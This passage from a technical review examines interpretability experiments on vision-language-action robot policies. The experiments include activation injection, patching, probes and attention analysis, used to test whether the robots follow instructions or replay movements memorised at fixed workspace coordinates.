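The condition on the right excludes cases in which the movement resembles both tasks almost equally. The formula applies to single steps, but the published counts are per episode.

Suppose that at one step the command was 10 millimetres forward in task A and 10 millimetres to the left in task B. Under injection, the policy commands 8 millimetres forward and 6 to the left. This command has a length of $\sqrt{8^2+6^2}=10$, so its cosine is $8/10=0.8$ with A's command and $6/10=0.6$ with B's. The difference of 0.2 is above 0.05, so the step counts as following task A. If the policy instead commanded 10.5 millimetres forward and 10 to the left, the cosines would be 0.724 and 0.690. The difference of 0.034 is below 0.05, so the step would be a tie.

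The first command counts fully as an override even though it points 37 degrees away from task A's command. The measure therefore shows which of two movements the arm's movement resembles more, and a high override rate does not mean that the arm reproduced task A.

| Model | Episodes | Task B completed | Override rate, ties excluded | Override rate, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
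| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% (hand velocity) |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% (hand velocity) |

The choice of measure does not affect the result for π0.5, because only 0.3% of its episodes were ties. SmolVLA's figures also agree, but only because its classifier never declared a tie. X-VLA's rate falls from 99.8% to 52.8% when ties count and the comparison uses hand velocity, and to 39.5% when ties count and the comparison uses commands.

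The drop for GR00T comes mainly from comparing the hand's velocity instead of the commands, although the second figure also rests on fewer episodes, 180 instead of 270. Ties made up only 5.6% of GR00T's episodes, so they cannot explain the drop. A command includes rotation and the state of the gripper as well as the hand's movement, so two commands may be similar largely because both keep the gripper open, even though the hand goes somewhere else. An engineer who wants to know where the arm went should probably trust the 6.7% more. Grant and colleagues advise comparing models only within one measure, but they describe the OpenVLA-OFT figures as comparisons of commands in one appendix and of hand velocity in another.

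Random vectors did not have the same effect on π0.5. The robot's movement was closer to task A's than to task B's in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would give, and its average cosine with either task was close to zero. The random vectors still disrupted the robot, reducing its success on task B from 95% to 30% on one LIBERO suite and from 92% to 0% on another. Failure at task B is therefore poor evidence that an injection has made the robot attempt task A instead.

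Two further tests examined the path as a whole. Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses two paths in time to match them as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance between them. By this measure, π0.5's path under injection was closer to task A's in 90.7% of episodes on the suite that varies goals and in 86.4% on the suite that varies spatial relations. On the mixed suite of longer tasks, it was closer in only 45.8%, although the cosine measure gave 95.8% for the same 24 episodes. The researchers attribute the low figure to many injected rollouts being short, which makes them more similar to whichever task's path is shorter.

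In the other test, they injected task A's recorded steps in random order. The override rate fell only from 100% to 87.0% on one version of π0.5 and stayed between 70% and 83% on three others. A shuffled sequence isn't task A, so much of the override rate must reflect a general direction of travel. The rate alone doesn't show that the arm carried out the whole movement in order.

### The same injection on a real arm

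The better evidence for that comes from a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. The fine-tuned model completed the tasks in 160 of 210 attempts. They used two of the tasks for injection, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. As in simulation, they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert and kept the instruction for task B. They classified each rollout by what the arm did, which avoids the difficulties with cosines.

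| Condition | Injected: stack blocks. Instructed: toy in bowl | Injected: toy in bowl. Instructed: stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 followed the injected task | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random vectors of equal length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The count of 18 out of 26 rollouts understates the effect. The arm began by reaching for the toy in all 26. The toy is soft, so the gripper failed to hold it in the eight rollouts that ended differently, and those went wrong only after that failure.

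The researchers then moved the object that the injected task needed by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, 25 for each task, the arm went to where the object had been during the recording. The gripper closed on nothing or, when the two blocks had been swapped, the arm smoothly stacked them in the wrong order. A shift of about a centimetre was enough to make the grasp fail.

Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned VLAs learn movements bound to fixed coordinates in the workspace. In a familiar scene, the policy selects one of these movements and runs it regardless of where the objects now are. This would explain why the soup lands on the floor when the basket is moved five centimetres.

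### What overwriting the last layers guarantees

There is a serious problem with using the injection results to support this conclusion. In π0.5, the action expert starts from random noise $\varepsilon$ and adds a correction to it in each of ten passes. If $V$ is the sum of the corrections, the recorded action in task A was

$$a_A=\varepsilon_A+V_A$$

Each correction is calculated from the output of the last layer. If the engineer overwrites that output with task A's, every correction is task A's as well, whatever the camera shows. The action in task B becomes

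$$a_{\text{inj}}=\varepsilon_B+V_A=a_A+(\varepsilon_B-\varepsilon_A)$$

Neither the scene nor the instruction of task B appears on the right-hand side. Grant and colleagues give this formula in an appendix on the physical arm. When they also reused task A's noise in simulation, the output matched the recorded action exactly. With fresh noise, it differed by 2.18 in one draw and 3.73 in another, although the action had a size of only 1.03. They reused the noise on the UR10e because the override was otherwise weak and the gripper moved too far. They did not control the noise in the main simulation experiments, which may be why the movements often resembled task A's without matching them.

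Under these conditions the arm could not have gone to the displaced object, because no information about the object could reach the motors. An engineer would get much the same result by recording the motor commands from task A and replaying them. The 50 successes in 50 trials show that the injection worked as intended on a real robot, but not whether the policy would have looked for the object without the injection.

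The researchers cut the fine-tuning data from 1,693 episodes to 168, and the override still worked in 54 of 54 episodes. They take this to mean that the binding does not come from the number of demonstrations. But if the overwrite fixes the output, the override should work nearly 100% of the time however the policy was trained. For the same reason, the experiment cannot easily test their prediction that more varied training data will make policies harder to override.

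The override rate was 52.1% in SmolVLA, where the hook replaced only part of what each layer adds to the residual stream, so information about the current scene could still get through. This fits the idea that the near-perfect rates in other models depend on blocking that information, but it is only a hint because the models differ in many other ways.

The researchers also injected π0.5 at partial strength. At strength $\alpha$, the layer's output was a mixture of the current activation and the recorded one:

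$$h=(1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{current}}+\alpha\,h_{\text{recorded}}$$

| Strength $\alpha$ | Episodes following task A | Task B completed | Cosine with A | Cosine with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 0.360 | 0.904 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 | 0.475 | 0.782 |
| 0.5 | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 | 0.705 | 0.312 |
| 0.75 | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 0.604 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 | 0.551 | 0.147 |

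They interpret these results as a gradual bias on the movement rather than a switch that turns on a stored program. Half strength redirects nearly every episode. However, the mixing happened at layer 16 and again at layer 17, which builds on layer 16's output, so the final output is roughly $1-0.5^2=75\%$ task A at half strength and about 44% at quarter strength. An arm that averaged the two movements would also switch tasks somewhere between quarter and half strength.

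Movement to fixed coordinates is only one possible interpretation of a replay. In LIBERO, the commands are changes in the hand's position, so a replayed sequence should end in the same place only if it starts in the same place. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the movement might instead be tied to coordinates relative to the scene. Shifting the robot and all the objects together in the simulator would distinguish these interpretations, but they did not try it.

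The injections do show that the last layers of π0.5's action expert hold enough information to produce the movement, and that the motors act on it. The random vectors confirm that the movement depends on the content of the activations. To learn how the policy computes that content, engineers have to intervene earlier in the network, where the rest of it can still respond to the scene.

### Intervening earlier in the network

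Grant and colleagues first looked for a division of labour between the parts of a policy in SmolVLA. Injecting task A into its action expert gave an override rate of 78.6%, compared with 25.6% for the vision-language part. After an injection into the expert, the arm moved decisively to the wrong place, whereas after one into the vision-language part it tended to stall until time ran out. The researchers propose using this difference to diagnose faults in models with separate parts. A decisive movement to the wrong place suggests a fault in the expert, and a failure to commit to any movement suggests one in the vision-language part. Because this rule comes from faults they created by injection, it gives engineers only a first guess. An arm could just as well go to the wrong place because the vision-language part chose the wrong object.

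A more careful experiment tested whether the vision-language part selects the goal. In scenes with several possible goals, the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They had measured how the activations at the instruction's positions change when the real instruction replaces the filler. For π0.5, they averaged this change into a single direction and added it at layer 2 of the backbone. The robot then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 with the real instruction, 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 2 with the direction from another task.

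This result is stronger evidence about normal operation than the injections into the last layers, because everything after layer 2 still ran on the current camera images. Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, though not always in the same form, and failed on OpenVLA-OFT. However, the edit came from successful runs in the same scene, so it restored a goal that the policy could already pursue there, and it was never tested against a different instruction. The test also can't show whether the edit specified an object or its location, because the object stayed in the same place.

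*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) separates them by swapping the positions of two objects. The researchers studied π0.5 and two related models, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2. Suppose the robot's instruction is to pick up an apple on the left, with a banana on the right. The researchers patch in activations from a second run, called the donor, and see whether the arm changes sides. What they should see depends on the information in the patch:

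| Donor run | Patch carries the object's name | Patch carries the layout | Patch carries the target's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped, instruction names the banana | Arm changes sides | Arm changes sides | Arm stays left |
| Same layout, instruction names the banana | Changes sides | Stays left | Changes sides |
| Objects swapped, instruction names the apple | Stays left | Changes sides | Changes sides |

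In the first row, the target is on the left in both runs, so a patch that carries only a location has no effect. A patch that carries the word "banana" sends the arm to the right, where the banana is in the scene in front of the robot.

They measured the result as a share of the distance between two predicted paths. With $\tau_{\text{patch}}$ for the patched path, $\tau_o$ for the original one and $\tau_{\text{ref}}$ for the path the policy takes when told to pick up the other object,

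$$E=\frac{\langle \tau_{\text{patch}}-\tau_o,\ \tau_{\text{ref}}-\tau_o\rangle}{\lVert \tau_{\text{ref}}-\tau_o\rVert^2}$$

An $E$ of 0 means the patch had no effect in that direction, and an $E$ of 1 means the path shifted all the way to the other object. $E$ is more informative than an override rate because a small deflection gets a small score. The paired runs also used the same noise, which avoids the error in the simulated injections.

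When the noun's position was patched in early layers, the arm went to the newly named object at its current location, as the first column predicts, even though the donor's target had been on the other side. Patches to image positions in early layers transferred the layout. Deeper in the backbone, patches to the text positions transferred the target's location, even when the two instructions were identical. In π0.5, where image positions can take in the instruction, patches to some of those positions also transferred the location.

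The action expert receives this location through only a few layers. In MolmoBot, patching a single connection, at layer 24 of 36, shifted the path by over 50% of the distance, and patching three adjacent connections shifted it by nearly 70%. For π0.5, the figures were over 35% and over 70%. When only the target's location stayed the same, no patch to these connections moved the path by more than about 2%. The expert therefore mainly receives a place to go, already worked out from the words and the image.

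These experiments covered only the first moment of each episode, with 13 pairs of objects and two possible locations. To check whether the finding held for complete tasks, the researchers retrained MolmoBot with connections only at layers 23 to 25. Across 3,000 simulated episodes, it succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the original. A version adapted to use only layer 12 had a success rate of 17.8%, while one adapted in the same way to use only layer 24 had a success rate of 44.5%. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials with its expert limited to three layers of the backbone and in 64 without the restriction.

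If the network works out a location before it forms the movement, its late activations will specify a particular place whether the policy tracks objects or replays a memorised path. Injecting them into a changed scene will then send the arm to the old place in both cases, so the injections can't be used to distinguish the two policies.

### Moving the objects and leaving the policy alone

The most direct test of the fixed-coordinates hypothesis is to move the target object, which requires no access to the network's internals. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, did this in the LIBERO suite that varies the object to pick up. The target is normally at the centre of the scene in five of the suite's ten tasks and in the top-right corner in the other five. When it was anywhere else, π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and another policy, UniVLA, all had a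 success rate of 0%. The arm went to the target's old location, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket.

Li also ran the original tasks with only two instructions, "pick up the cream cheese" whenever the target was at the centre and "pick up the alphabet soup" whenever it was in the corner. The four policies still picked up the original task's target in 86% to 99% of rollouts, although the cream cheese and soup were elsewhere in the scene. For these policies, "cream cheese" meant something like "the object at the centre". This may also explain why OpenVLA-OFT still completed task B in 19.7% of the injected episodes on this suite. If both tasks' targets are at the centre, task A's movement will pick up task B's object.

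For each task, Li ran the policy π0 on 20 demonstrations and averaged the activations at the instruction's token positions in every layer to get a "text latent". With a blank instruction, π0 succeeded in 16% to 28% of rollouts, depending on the suite. Adding the text latent to the activations raised the success rate to between 81% and 94%. The latents therefore contain most of what the policy needs to choose a task.

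Li then combined two tasks by changing the mixture as the robot moved. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the text latents, the edit simplifies to

$$h'=h+(1-2\alpha)(T_1-T_2)$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 over the course of the rollout. The edit pushes the policy towards the first task at the start, has no effect halfway through, and pushes towards the second task at the end. On 20 new tasks, each of which joined a grasp from one demonstration to a placement from another, π0's success rose from 9% to 83%. Simply switching from one instruction to the other halfway through gave 69%. So π0 is not limited to replaying whole demonstrations from start to finish, because it can leave one movement and join another.

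The parts that the method combined still directed the arm to the locations used in training. For one of the new tasks, Li put a carton of orange juice where the wine bottle had stood in training and moved the bottle to another spot within reach. Given the instruction and text latent for picking up the wine bottle, the arm went to the bottle's old location and picked up the juice. Across four tasks of this kind, the method worked 85% of the time.

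These results support the hypothesis for policies fine-tuned on LIBERO, where objects hardly move between demonstrations, but not for VLAs in general. Grant and colleagues report, without giving a count, that π0.5 on the UR10e went to the displaced object when told to carry out the same task without injection. They attribute the fixed coordinates in the UR10e tests to the injected activations. They also note that after an injected sequence ended, the arm performed fragments of its trained tasks at their trained coordinates, which suggests that the same policy could return to memorised places in an unfamiliar situation. Whether a policy tracks an object or returns to a memorised place may therefore depend on the training data and the circumstances, so an engineer has to test the particular policy that failed.

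In the soup example, the engineer would first run the unmodified policy with the basket in several different places. If the can always lands where the basket used to stand, the policy is not responding to the move. The engineer could then record activations with the basket in its old and new positions, keeping the instruction and noise the same, and patch activations from one run into the other at successive layers. If patches to early image positions shift the hand by about five centimetres, the policy uses the basket's position and the error has another cause. If no patch before the action expert has any effect, the new position does not reach the part of the network that forms the movement.

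## Tracing why a robot picks up the wrong object

An engineer can also leave every object in place and change one word of the instruction to request a different object. If the robot still picks up the object it learned to pick up in that scene, a fault has occurred somewhere between processing the word and moving. *Encoded but Not in Control*, by Jiang, Cao and colleagues, deliberately produces this fault in four policies, then examines their internal states to rule out possible causes.

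### One changed word

The main tests use the ten scenes of the LIBERO suite that varies the object to pick up. As in the probing experiment described earlier, only the target named in the instruction changes, for example from "ketchup" to "milk". The robot can see and reach all six possible targets, but in training each scene always had the same target. The researchers ran the same kind of test on a real robot, using six scenes.

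π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are VLAs. FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the camera image will change. The table shows which object the arm made a committed approach to, and how often it completed the task with that object.

| Policy | Approached named object | Completed task with it | Approached original object | Completed task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
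| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The arm usually completed the task with the wrong object, so its grasping and motor control were working. But nothing on the table had moved, so the figures can't show whether the policies were directing the arm to the ketchup or to the spot where that scene's target always stands. Li's experiments make the spot more likely, because the arm went to the old spot and took whatever was there.

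### Does the instruction matter at all?

The simplest explanation is that the policies ignore the instruction. To test this, Jiang and colleagues replaced the object names with random nouns, or the whole instruction with a random sentence like "Find the rusty lamp and bring it to the river", and measured success at the original task. On the object suite, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 96.6% with random nouns and to 64.9% with random sentences. On the suite that varies the goal, it fell from 98.0% to 81.5% with random nouns and to 11.7% with random sentences. The instruction clearly has some effect, although a strange sentence may disrupt a policy only because it is unlike anything in the training data.

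Grant and colleagues found a similar difference between the two suites when they left the instruction empty:

| Model | Object suite, correct instruction | Object suite, empty | Goal suite, correct instruction | Goal suite, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

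The tasks in the goal suite share a scene, so a policy needs the instruction to tell them apart. Because Jiang and colleagues used checkpoints fine-tuned on all of LIBERO, the same π0.5 that takes the ketchup when told to take the milk can choose the right goal in another scene almost every time. The model can use instructions, but in the object suite the scene alone identified the target, so training there did little to teach it what the names referred to.

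SmolVLA does not fit this pattern, because it failed all 500 attempts on the object suite without an instruction. Another SmolVLA checkpoint, trained for the simulated benchmark MetaWorld, succeeded in 82.0% of attempts on easy tasks without an instruction and 85.0% with one. Two checkpoints of the same model can therefore differ in how much they depend on the instruction.

Grant and colleagues also put "do not" in front of the task. π0.5 carried out the forbidden task in 96.7% of 30 attempts, compared with 86.7% when told to do it. The difference is only three attempts, so "do not" probably doesn't encourage the robot, but it doesn't stop the robot either. A likely reason is that demonstrations show robots completing tasks, so a policy trained on them has never had to respond to a prohibition.

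### Is the new target encoded?

A policy might respond to an instruction's wording without retaining which object it names. To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the object from the average activation across the instruction's token positions. They used 60 scene-object combinations in simulation and 36 on the real robot. In both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the probes were almost perfectly accurate before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had not erased the object's name.

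It rules out little else, because the network receives the word "milk" at those same positions. A probe could recognise the word even if the network had never connected it with the carton on the table. *STAGE* (Jin, Liang and Shen, 2026) confirmed this concern when its probes on OpenVLA identified a named target with 100% accuracy even though the network received only the text.

They then made the test harder by leaving out the target's name, as in "pick up the object to the right of the black bowl", so the network had to combine the words with the image to find the target. Each of 180 test pairs used one image with two different instructions. The probe's decoded target changed with the instruction in every pair, a sensitivity of 1.000. Sensitivity was 0.594 with no image and 0.656 with the wrong image, so the wording still revealed a good deal about the target. But on the 100 pairs where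 at least one of these controls failed, the probe with the correct image still scored 1.000.

The robot's movement changed noticeably in far fewer cases (9.4% of all 180 pairs and 6.0% of the 100 harder ones). This is stronger evidence than Jiang and colleagues' probes provide that a policy can encode information without using it, because OpenVLA must have related the words to the picture. But the evidence covers only OpenVLA, and the other policies may fail at an earlier point.

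### Does the change reach the movement?

The new target might also fail to influence the action module at all. To check this, Jiang and colleagues used an action lens. In each of π0.5's ten passes, an output layer converts activations from the action expert's last layer into a correction to the movement. The lens applies the same output layer, without extra training, to activations from earlier layers, which gives a rough version of the movement at each depth. It is based on the logit lens, which reads a language model's intermediate layers as if they were its final output.

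For pass $s$ and layer $l$, the draft under instruction $q$ is

$$\hat A_q^{(s,l)}=X_q^{(s)}+\Delta_s\,R_s\!\left(h_q^{(s,l)}\right)$$

Here $X_q^{(s)}$ is the partly formed movement at the start of the pass, $h_q^{(s,l)}$ is the activation, $R_s$ is the policy's own output layer, and $\Delta_s$ is the size of the step. The lens then measures how far this draft deviates from the draft under the original instruction:

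$$D_q^{(s,l)}=\frac{1}{HC}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(\hat A_{q,i,c}^{(s,l)}-\hat A_{\text{orig},i,c}^{(s,l)}\right)^2$$

$H$ is the number of movements in the chunk, and $C$ is the seven numbers that describe each movement.

The researchers recorded one successful rollout per model. At each point where the policy had planned a new chunk, they recomputed the movement with a different instruction but the same images, joint readings and initial noise. They did not execute the recomputed movements. In all four policies, random sentences caused the largest deviations, followed by the names of other visible objects and then the names of absent ones. The deviations generally grew in later passes. These results rule out the explanation that the changed instruction never affects the action module.

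However, the measure does not show the direction of a change. If one of the seven numbers in a single movement differs by 0.7, the deviation is $0.49/7=0.07$, whether the hand has shifted towards the milk or away from it. Some of the growth in later passes may also have accumulated from earlier ones, since each pass starts from a draft that earlier passes have already altered. Without a comparison with harmless rewording, it is hard to judge whether a given deviation is large.

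Jin, Liang and Shen did make that comparison, but only for the final action. They divided the difference in each of the action's seven numbers by that number's usual spread, then took the length of the resulting vector. They counted an action as changed only if this length exceeded 95% of those produced by paraphrases of the same instruction. In 600 cases where they named a different target, OpenVLA's action passed this threshold 6.8% of the time. About 5% of paraphrases pass it by definition, so a new target changed the action only slightly more often than rewording did. The median difference was 1.20 for a new target and 1.07 for a paraphrase. The threshold may therefore be high partly because rewording changes OpenVLA's action more than it should.

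Adding "do not" to a command had a similarly small effect. The change in OpenVLA's action stayed below the threshold for 93.2% of negated commands. Octo, a smaller policy, was more responsive and changed its action for 42.7% of new targets, but the change stayed below Octo's own threshold for 70.2% of negated commands.

The researchers compared the direction of OpenVLA's first movement with the directions to the intended object and a competing one. When the instructions described the target by its position, 54.5% of movements pointed more clearly towards the intended object, 28.5% pointed more clearly towards the competitor, and the rest were ambiguous. The directions to the two objects differed by at least 45 degrees in only 44 of the 600 examples, so many of these movements would have brought the hand closer to both.

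In short rollouts, changing the instruction to name a different object did not make a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO more likely to approach that object. Over 20 steps, the robot approached the newly named object in 69.7% of 300 attempts. From the same starting states, it approached that same object in 79.7% of attempts when told to fetch the original one.

### What the attention weights show

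In a transformer, attention determines how much one position draws from each of the others. Jiang and colleagues used it to estimate how much the instruction contributes to the action. Looking at the attention weights alone would be misleading, because a position can receive a large weight and still add only a short vector. They therefore measured the vectors themselves:

$$e_{ij}=\sum_{\ell,h}A^{\ell}_{hij}\,v^{\ell}_{hj}W^{\ell}_{h},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{\lVert e_{ij}\rVert}{\sum_{j'}\lVert e_{ij'}\rVert}$$

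An attention head is one of several parallel attention computations in a layer. Head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives source position $j$ the weight $A^{\ell}_{hij}$ when it updates action position $i$, and this weight multiplies the vector $v^{\ell}_{hj}W^{\ell}_{h}$. The share $s_{ij}$ compares the total from source $j$ with the totals from all sources.

For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. For GR00T N1.7, it was 18.5% to 23.4% on LIBERO, 13.5% on the real robot and about 12% on RoboTwin 2.0. Jiang and colleagues conclude that instruction positions contribute relatively little to the action.

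But the instruction's share is a poor guide to how much the instruction matters. On RoboTwin's standard setting, random sentences reduced π0.5's success rate from 72.8% to 48.9%, a loss of about a third. The relative loss was about the same on LIBERO's object suite, where the instruction's share was roughly 15 times as large.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) provide a likely explanation in *VLA-Trace*. They blocked attention between selected parts of a policy and counted successes over 200 attempts per suite.

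| Blocked connection | π0.5, goal suite | π0.5, object suite | OpenVLA, goal suite | OpenVLA, object suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 99.5% | 74.5% | 74.0% |
| From text to action | 96.5% | 98.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| From images to action | 4.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| Between text and images, before the action | 11.5% | 71.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

π0.5 needs the instruction on the goal suite, yet its success rate did not fall when the action expert could no longer read the text. It did fall when the text and images could not exchange information beforehand. The instruction must therefore reach the action expert mainly through the image positions, which fits the patching experiments in the previous section that found the target's location there. An attention share credits this contribution to the images, so it underestimates the role of language. The object suite again depended less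 on the instruction: π0.5 still succeeded in 71.5% of attempts without the exchange.

OpenVLA places the image before the text, and each position can use information only from earlier positions, so the image positions cannot include information from the instruction. This may explain why OpenVLA failed completely when its access to the text was blocked. However, blocking a connection also puts a network in a state that never occurred in training, and Shi and colleagues warn against equating the resulting failures with those that occur naturally.

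Jiang and colleagues also looked at which part of the image the target's name attends to. In their example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention stayed on the tomato sauce, which the arm then grasped. If this happened in most failures, it would suggest that the policy links the new name to the wrong object. But they show only one example, and both names in it contain the word "sauce".

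Attention from the action positions to the image is even harder to use for diagnosis. When Shi and colleagues' robot had to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, this attention moved from the stove to the pot as the task progressed. A policy reaching for the wrong object might also attend to whatever it was about to touch, so its attention map could look just as sensible.

### Grouping activations by scene or object

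Jiang and colleagues then asked whether fine-tuning had changed how π0.5 organises what it encodes. They plotted the activations for the 60 combinations of scene and object using UMAP, a method that draws long vectors as points on a flat map and keeps similar ones close together where it can. Before fine-tuning, the points clustered by instructed object in all four layers shown. Afterwards, they still did so in layer 1, but clustered by scene in the middle layers. In the last layer they were more scattered, with some grouping by object.

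A flat map can distort distances, so the researchers also measured the change. They split the activations from before and after fine-tuning into the same 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation the scene and the object could account for. The part that only the scene explains is

$$U_{\text{scene}}=R^2_{\text{scene and object}}-R^2_{\text{object}}$$

For instance, if scene and object together explained 90% of a component's variation and the object alone explained 20%, $U_{\text{scene}}$ would be 70%. The formula for the object instead subtracts $R^2_{\text{scene}}$ from the combined figure. In every layer they analysed from layer 2 onwards, fine-tuning increased the part unique to the scene and reduced the part unique to the object in all 12 components.

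This explains how probes can stay accurate while the scene comes to dominate the activations. A probe needs only a consistent difference between "milk" and "ketchup", which can be small compared with the differences between scenes. The analysis shows that fine-tuning changed how the instruction is encoded, but that change may not cause the fault. Instruction positions in π0.5 can take in information from the images, so some dependence on the scene might be harmless. Repeating the analysis on a policy that does follow changed instructions would help. If the scene dominated that policy's activations just as much, the engineer would have to look for another cause.

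### What is still unexplained

None of these inspections identifies the step at which the policy selects the ketchup. Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction but did not intervene on the activations, and they acknowledge that their attention and grouping results don't establish a cause. At least two explanations remain. The policy may never connect the word "milk" with the carton in the image, or it may make the connection but still pass the action expert a location from the familiar scene. The first would call for training that links names to objects, and the second for training in which the correct object in a given scene depends on the instruction.

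Activation patching could separate them, but only with a suitable donor run. Copying activations from a "milk" run into a "ketchup" run is uninformative if the arm reaches for the ketchup in both. Jin, Liang and Shen had this problem when they patched layer 16 of OpenVLA on 100 examples. The patch pushed the action past their threshold in 7% of cases, but changing the instruction itself did so in only 8%, so even a perfect patch would have had little visible effect. An engineer working on π0.5 could instead copy activations from the 13% of attempts in which the arm did reach for the named object, and find the earliest layer at which this redirects a failed attempt.

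### Searching faster with attribution patching

Attribution patching makes such a search cheaper by estimating the effects at every layer and position from two ordinary passes and one backward pass, which calculates gradients. With $a_\ell^{\text{clean}}$ for the activation under the original instruction and $a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}$ for the one under the altered instruction, the estimate is

$$\text{effect}(\ell)\approx\left(a_\ell^{\text{clean}}-a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\right)\cdot\nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}}M$$

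The gradient $\nabla M$ gives the rate at which the measured output $M$ changes as each number in the activation changes slightly. The formula multiplies these rates by the actual differences and adds up the results, which assumes that $M$ changes linearly between the two activations. If $M$ curves, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose $M=x^2$ and the patch changes $x$ from 1 to −1. The gradient at 1 is 2 and the difference is −2, so the estimated effect is −4, but the true effect is 0.

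*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, by Wulff and Cangelosi, compares the estimate with exact patching on selected layers. The correlation between the two was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers reversed a direction in the instruction, such as "left" to "right", the estimate for several π0.5 layers was close to zero or slightly positive, while exact patching found clearly negative effects. An engineer who relied on the estimate for π0.5 could easily investigate the wrong layers, so it is worth checking a few with exact patching first.

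Wulff and Cangelosi tested changes to the instructions on 10,000 time steps from LIBERO's long tasks. They reversed directions, substituted synonyms, more general words or the names of objects absent from the scene, or left the instruction empty. Reversed directions and empty instructions had strong effects. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym, which is further evidence that object names have little influence in these tasks.

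However, $M$ was the predicted movement's error relative to the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right one and the policy correctly heads right, the error rises as it would if the policy were confused. The study also didn't run the robot, so its results show that a word influences the movement but not that the policy understands it.

### Why the studies disagree about language

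The studies seem to disagree partly because they measure different things. Wulff and Cangelosi measured whether changing the instruction alters the computation, and it does. Grant and colleagues measured whether the robot can still complete its task without an instruction, which depends on whether the scene identifies the task. Jiang and colleagues measured whether a new instruction redirects the robot to another object, and it rarely does. All three results can be true of the same policy. Wulff and Cangelosi make a similar point about Grant and colleagues' work when they say that a policy can be sensitive to language internally and still recover most of its behaviour from vision.

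The results also depend on how the researchers altered the instruction. On the object suite, π0.5 succeeded in 31.6% of attempts with an empty instruction, 64.9% with a random sentence and 96.6% with the usual sentence containing random nouns. The first figure comes from Grant and colleagues, who started each task from a single fixed layout, and the other two come from Jiang and colleagues, so they are not strictly comparable. Even so, π0.5 seems to take the kind of task from the form of the sentence and the object from the scene. If so, language will look important in a test that deletes the instruction and almost irrelevant in one that changes only a noun.

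Changing a noun can still have a large effect in other tasks. Shi and colleagues changed "moka pot" to "frypan" in one of LIBERO's long tasks, and success fell from 75% to 30%, although other edits made little difference. An engineer can't tell from the lower success rate whether the robot went for the frypan or failed in some other way. To find out whether a policy follows instructions, the engineer has to name another object within reach and record which object the arm goes for.

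## Robots trained to report their reasoning, progress and uncertainty

Developers can train a policy to output part of its intermediate state in readable form, instead of decoding its activations after training. The output may be a written plan, predicted quantities such as progress, or the current stage of the task. An engineer can read it while the robot runs, without a probe or a dictionary of features. But a policy can learn to produce accurate reports and still base its movements on something else, so these outputs need the same causal tests as decoded states.

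### Reasoning written before the movement

Embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT) trains a policy to reason step by step in text before it acts. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam et al., 2026) reports that ECoT's developers wanted people to be able to inspect and correct the plan. RT-H, a 2024 system, predicts each movement in words before it computes the command (Lou, Jing et al., *LM-X*, 2026).

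DeepThinkVLA is a recent policy of this kind, with 2.9 billion parameters. When told to turn on the stove, it first writes a few sentences that locate the stove, its knob and the robot's arm, then state the next action, turning the knob. It then produces ten movements in a single pass from the images, the instruction and this text. After those ten movements, it writes a new text. Because the policy uses the text as input, the text can affect the movements, unlike an explanation that a language model writes afterwards from the robot's log.

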